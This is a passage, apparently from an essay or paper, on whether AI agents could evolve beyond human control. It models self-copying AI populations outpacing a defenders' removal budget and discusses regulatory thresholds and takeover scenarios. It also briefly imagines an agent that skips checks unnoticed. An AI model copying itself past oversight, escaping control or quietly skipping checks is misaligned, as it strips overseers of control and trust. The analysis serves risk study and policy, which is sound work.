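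### For and against a sharp line

A gradual change in control can produce a sudden change in outcome. Suppose that each copy of an AI system makes 0.20 new copies a week, and that defenders can remove a quarter of the population each week, but never more than 2,500 copies because they have only so many staff. With $N$ copies running, the weekly change is

$$0.20N - \min(0.25N,\ 2{,}500)$$

Net growth is zero at 12,500 copies. A population of 12,000 makes 2,400 copies in the first week but loses 2,500. It keeps shrinking, and after about nine weeks it falls below 10,000, where the defenders can keep up again. A population of 13,000 grows by only 100 in the first week, but it reaches 25,000 after about 18 weeks, and its growth rate then climbs towards 20% a week. A small budget cut could also make a shrinking population grow. If the limit fell by a tenth, to 2,250 removals a week, the tipping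 point would drop to 11,250, and the population of 12,000 would start to grow.

This is a good reason for a regulator to act at a fixed threshold well short of the tipping point. Rana and Singh propose rules of this kind for high-impact agents. Developers would keep records of each lineage's prompts, memories, tools and merged models. No agent could acquire cloud servers by itself or deploy itself without supervision, and every variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke. Inspectors can check compliance with most of these rules without determining whether evolution has begun.

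Cats are a good argument that the line doesn't exist in nature. *Genetics of randomly bred cats support the cradle of cat domestication* describes freely breeding cats as semi-domesticated because they don't necessarily need human help to find mates, shelter or food. Few survive in the wild, but they reproduce fast enough to increase their numbers. *Community Engagement and the Effectiveness of Free-Roaming Cat Control Techniques* sorts cats by how much control people have over them, from indoor pets, to owned and "semi-owned" cats that roam, to feral cats that avoid people.

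Control of reproduction consists of several decisions, which different people can make or fail to make. Somebody who feeds a semi-owned cat makes its kittens more likely to survive but doesn't choose their father, and a neighbour can stop it from having more by getting it neutered. Similarly, an AI agent might choose when to copy itself while a hosting company decides whether to rent it a server, so there need not be a single date on which the agent gained control of its own copying.

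Even within one system, incentives may explain some traits and not others. A self-funded translation agent might be polite because the company that trained its model wanted politeness. Its translations might be good because customers pay for quality, and its habit of skipping checks might survive because it saves money without anyone noticing. The simulated market is a milder example. The price of tokens is enough to explain why agents wrote less, but not why they got the sums wrong, which also depends on the model calculating better when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlation appeared with or without selection.

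A sharp threshold therefore makes sense in a rule, although it is misleading as a description. A voting age, for example, is a fixed line even though judgement develops gradually. Similarly, a regulator can forbid AI agents from buying their own servers after a certain date. But a researcher studying whether human incentives explain an AI system's spread should consider one trait at a time.

### Explanation, blind selection and danger

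Much of the disagreement comes from treating three thresholds as one: the point where human incentives may stop explaining which AI systems spread, the point where blind selection may start, and the point where the outcome may become dangerous.

Human incentives can stop explaining the result even if selection isn't blind and the outcome isn't dangerous. Suppose a company lets its coding assistant choose a successor, and the assistant picks the candidate whose code it finds easiest to read. No human payoff explains that preference, but the assistant chose with foresight, so the selection wasn't blind, and a coding style harms nobody. Human incentives can also explain a dangerous outcome, as when an army breeds lethal AI systems and its officers control the copying and get what they want.

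Blind selection can't start while people decide on the copying and their payoffs explain the result, because then somebody is directing it. But blind selection can happen without danger. In Tierra, nobody chose which programs spread, and the worst outcome was a parasitic program inside one computer.

An AI system could also escape human control and become dangerous by planning its own improvements, without any blind selection. Boudry and Friederich exclude catastrophes caused by deceptive AI from their argument when selfishness doesn't build up gradually over generations, because such cases aren't Darwinian. They admit that it would be "a small consolation" to the victims that natural selection wasn't to blame. Their case against blind selection is therefore not evidence of safety, and they don't present it as such.

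AI systems may become dangerous before they stop depending on people. Cotra considers it plausible that they could take over while still relying on people for important physical work. Something similar happens in Lo and Zhao's model when selection still favours some help for people, but less than they need. If people paid more attention to which AI systems deserve help, helpful systems would still become more common. The incentive explanation would therefore still apply, but the human population would decline toward zero if AI could grow without human help.
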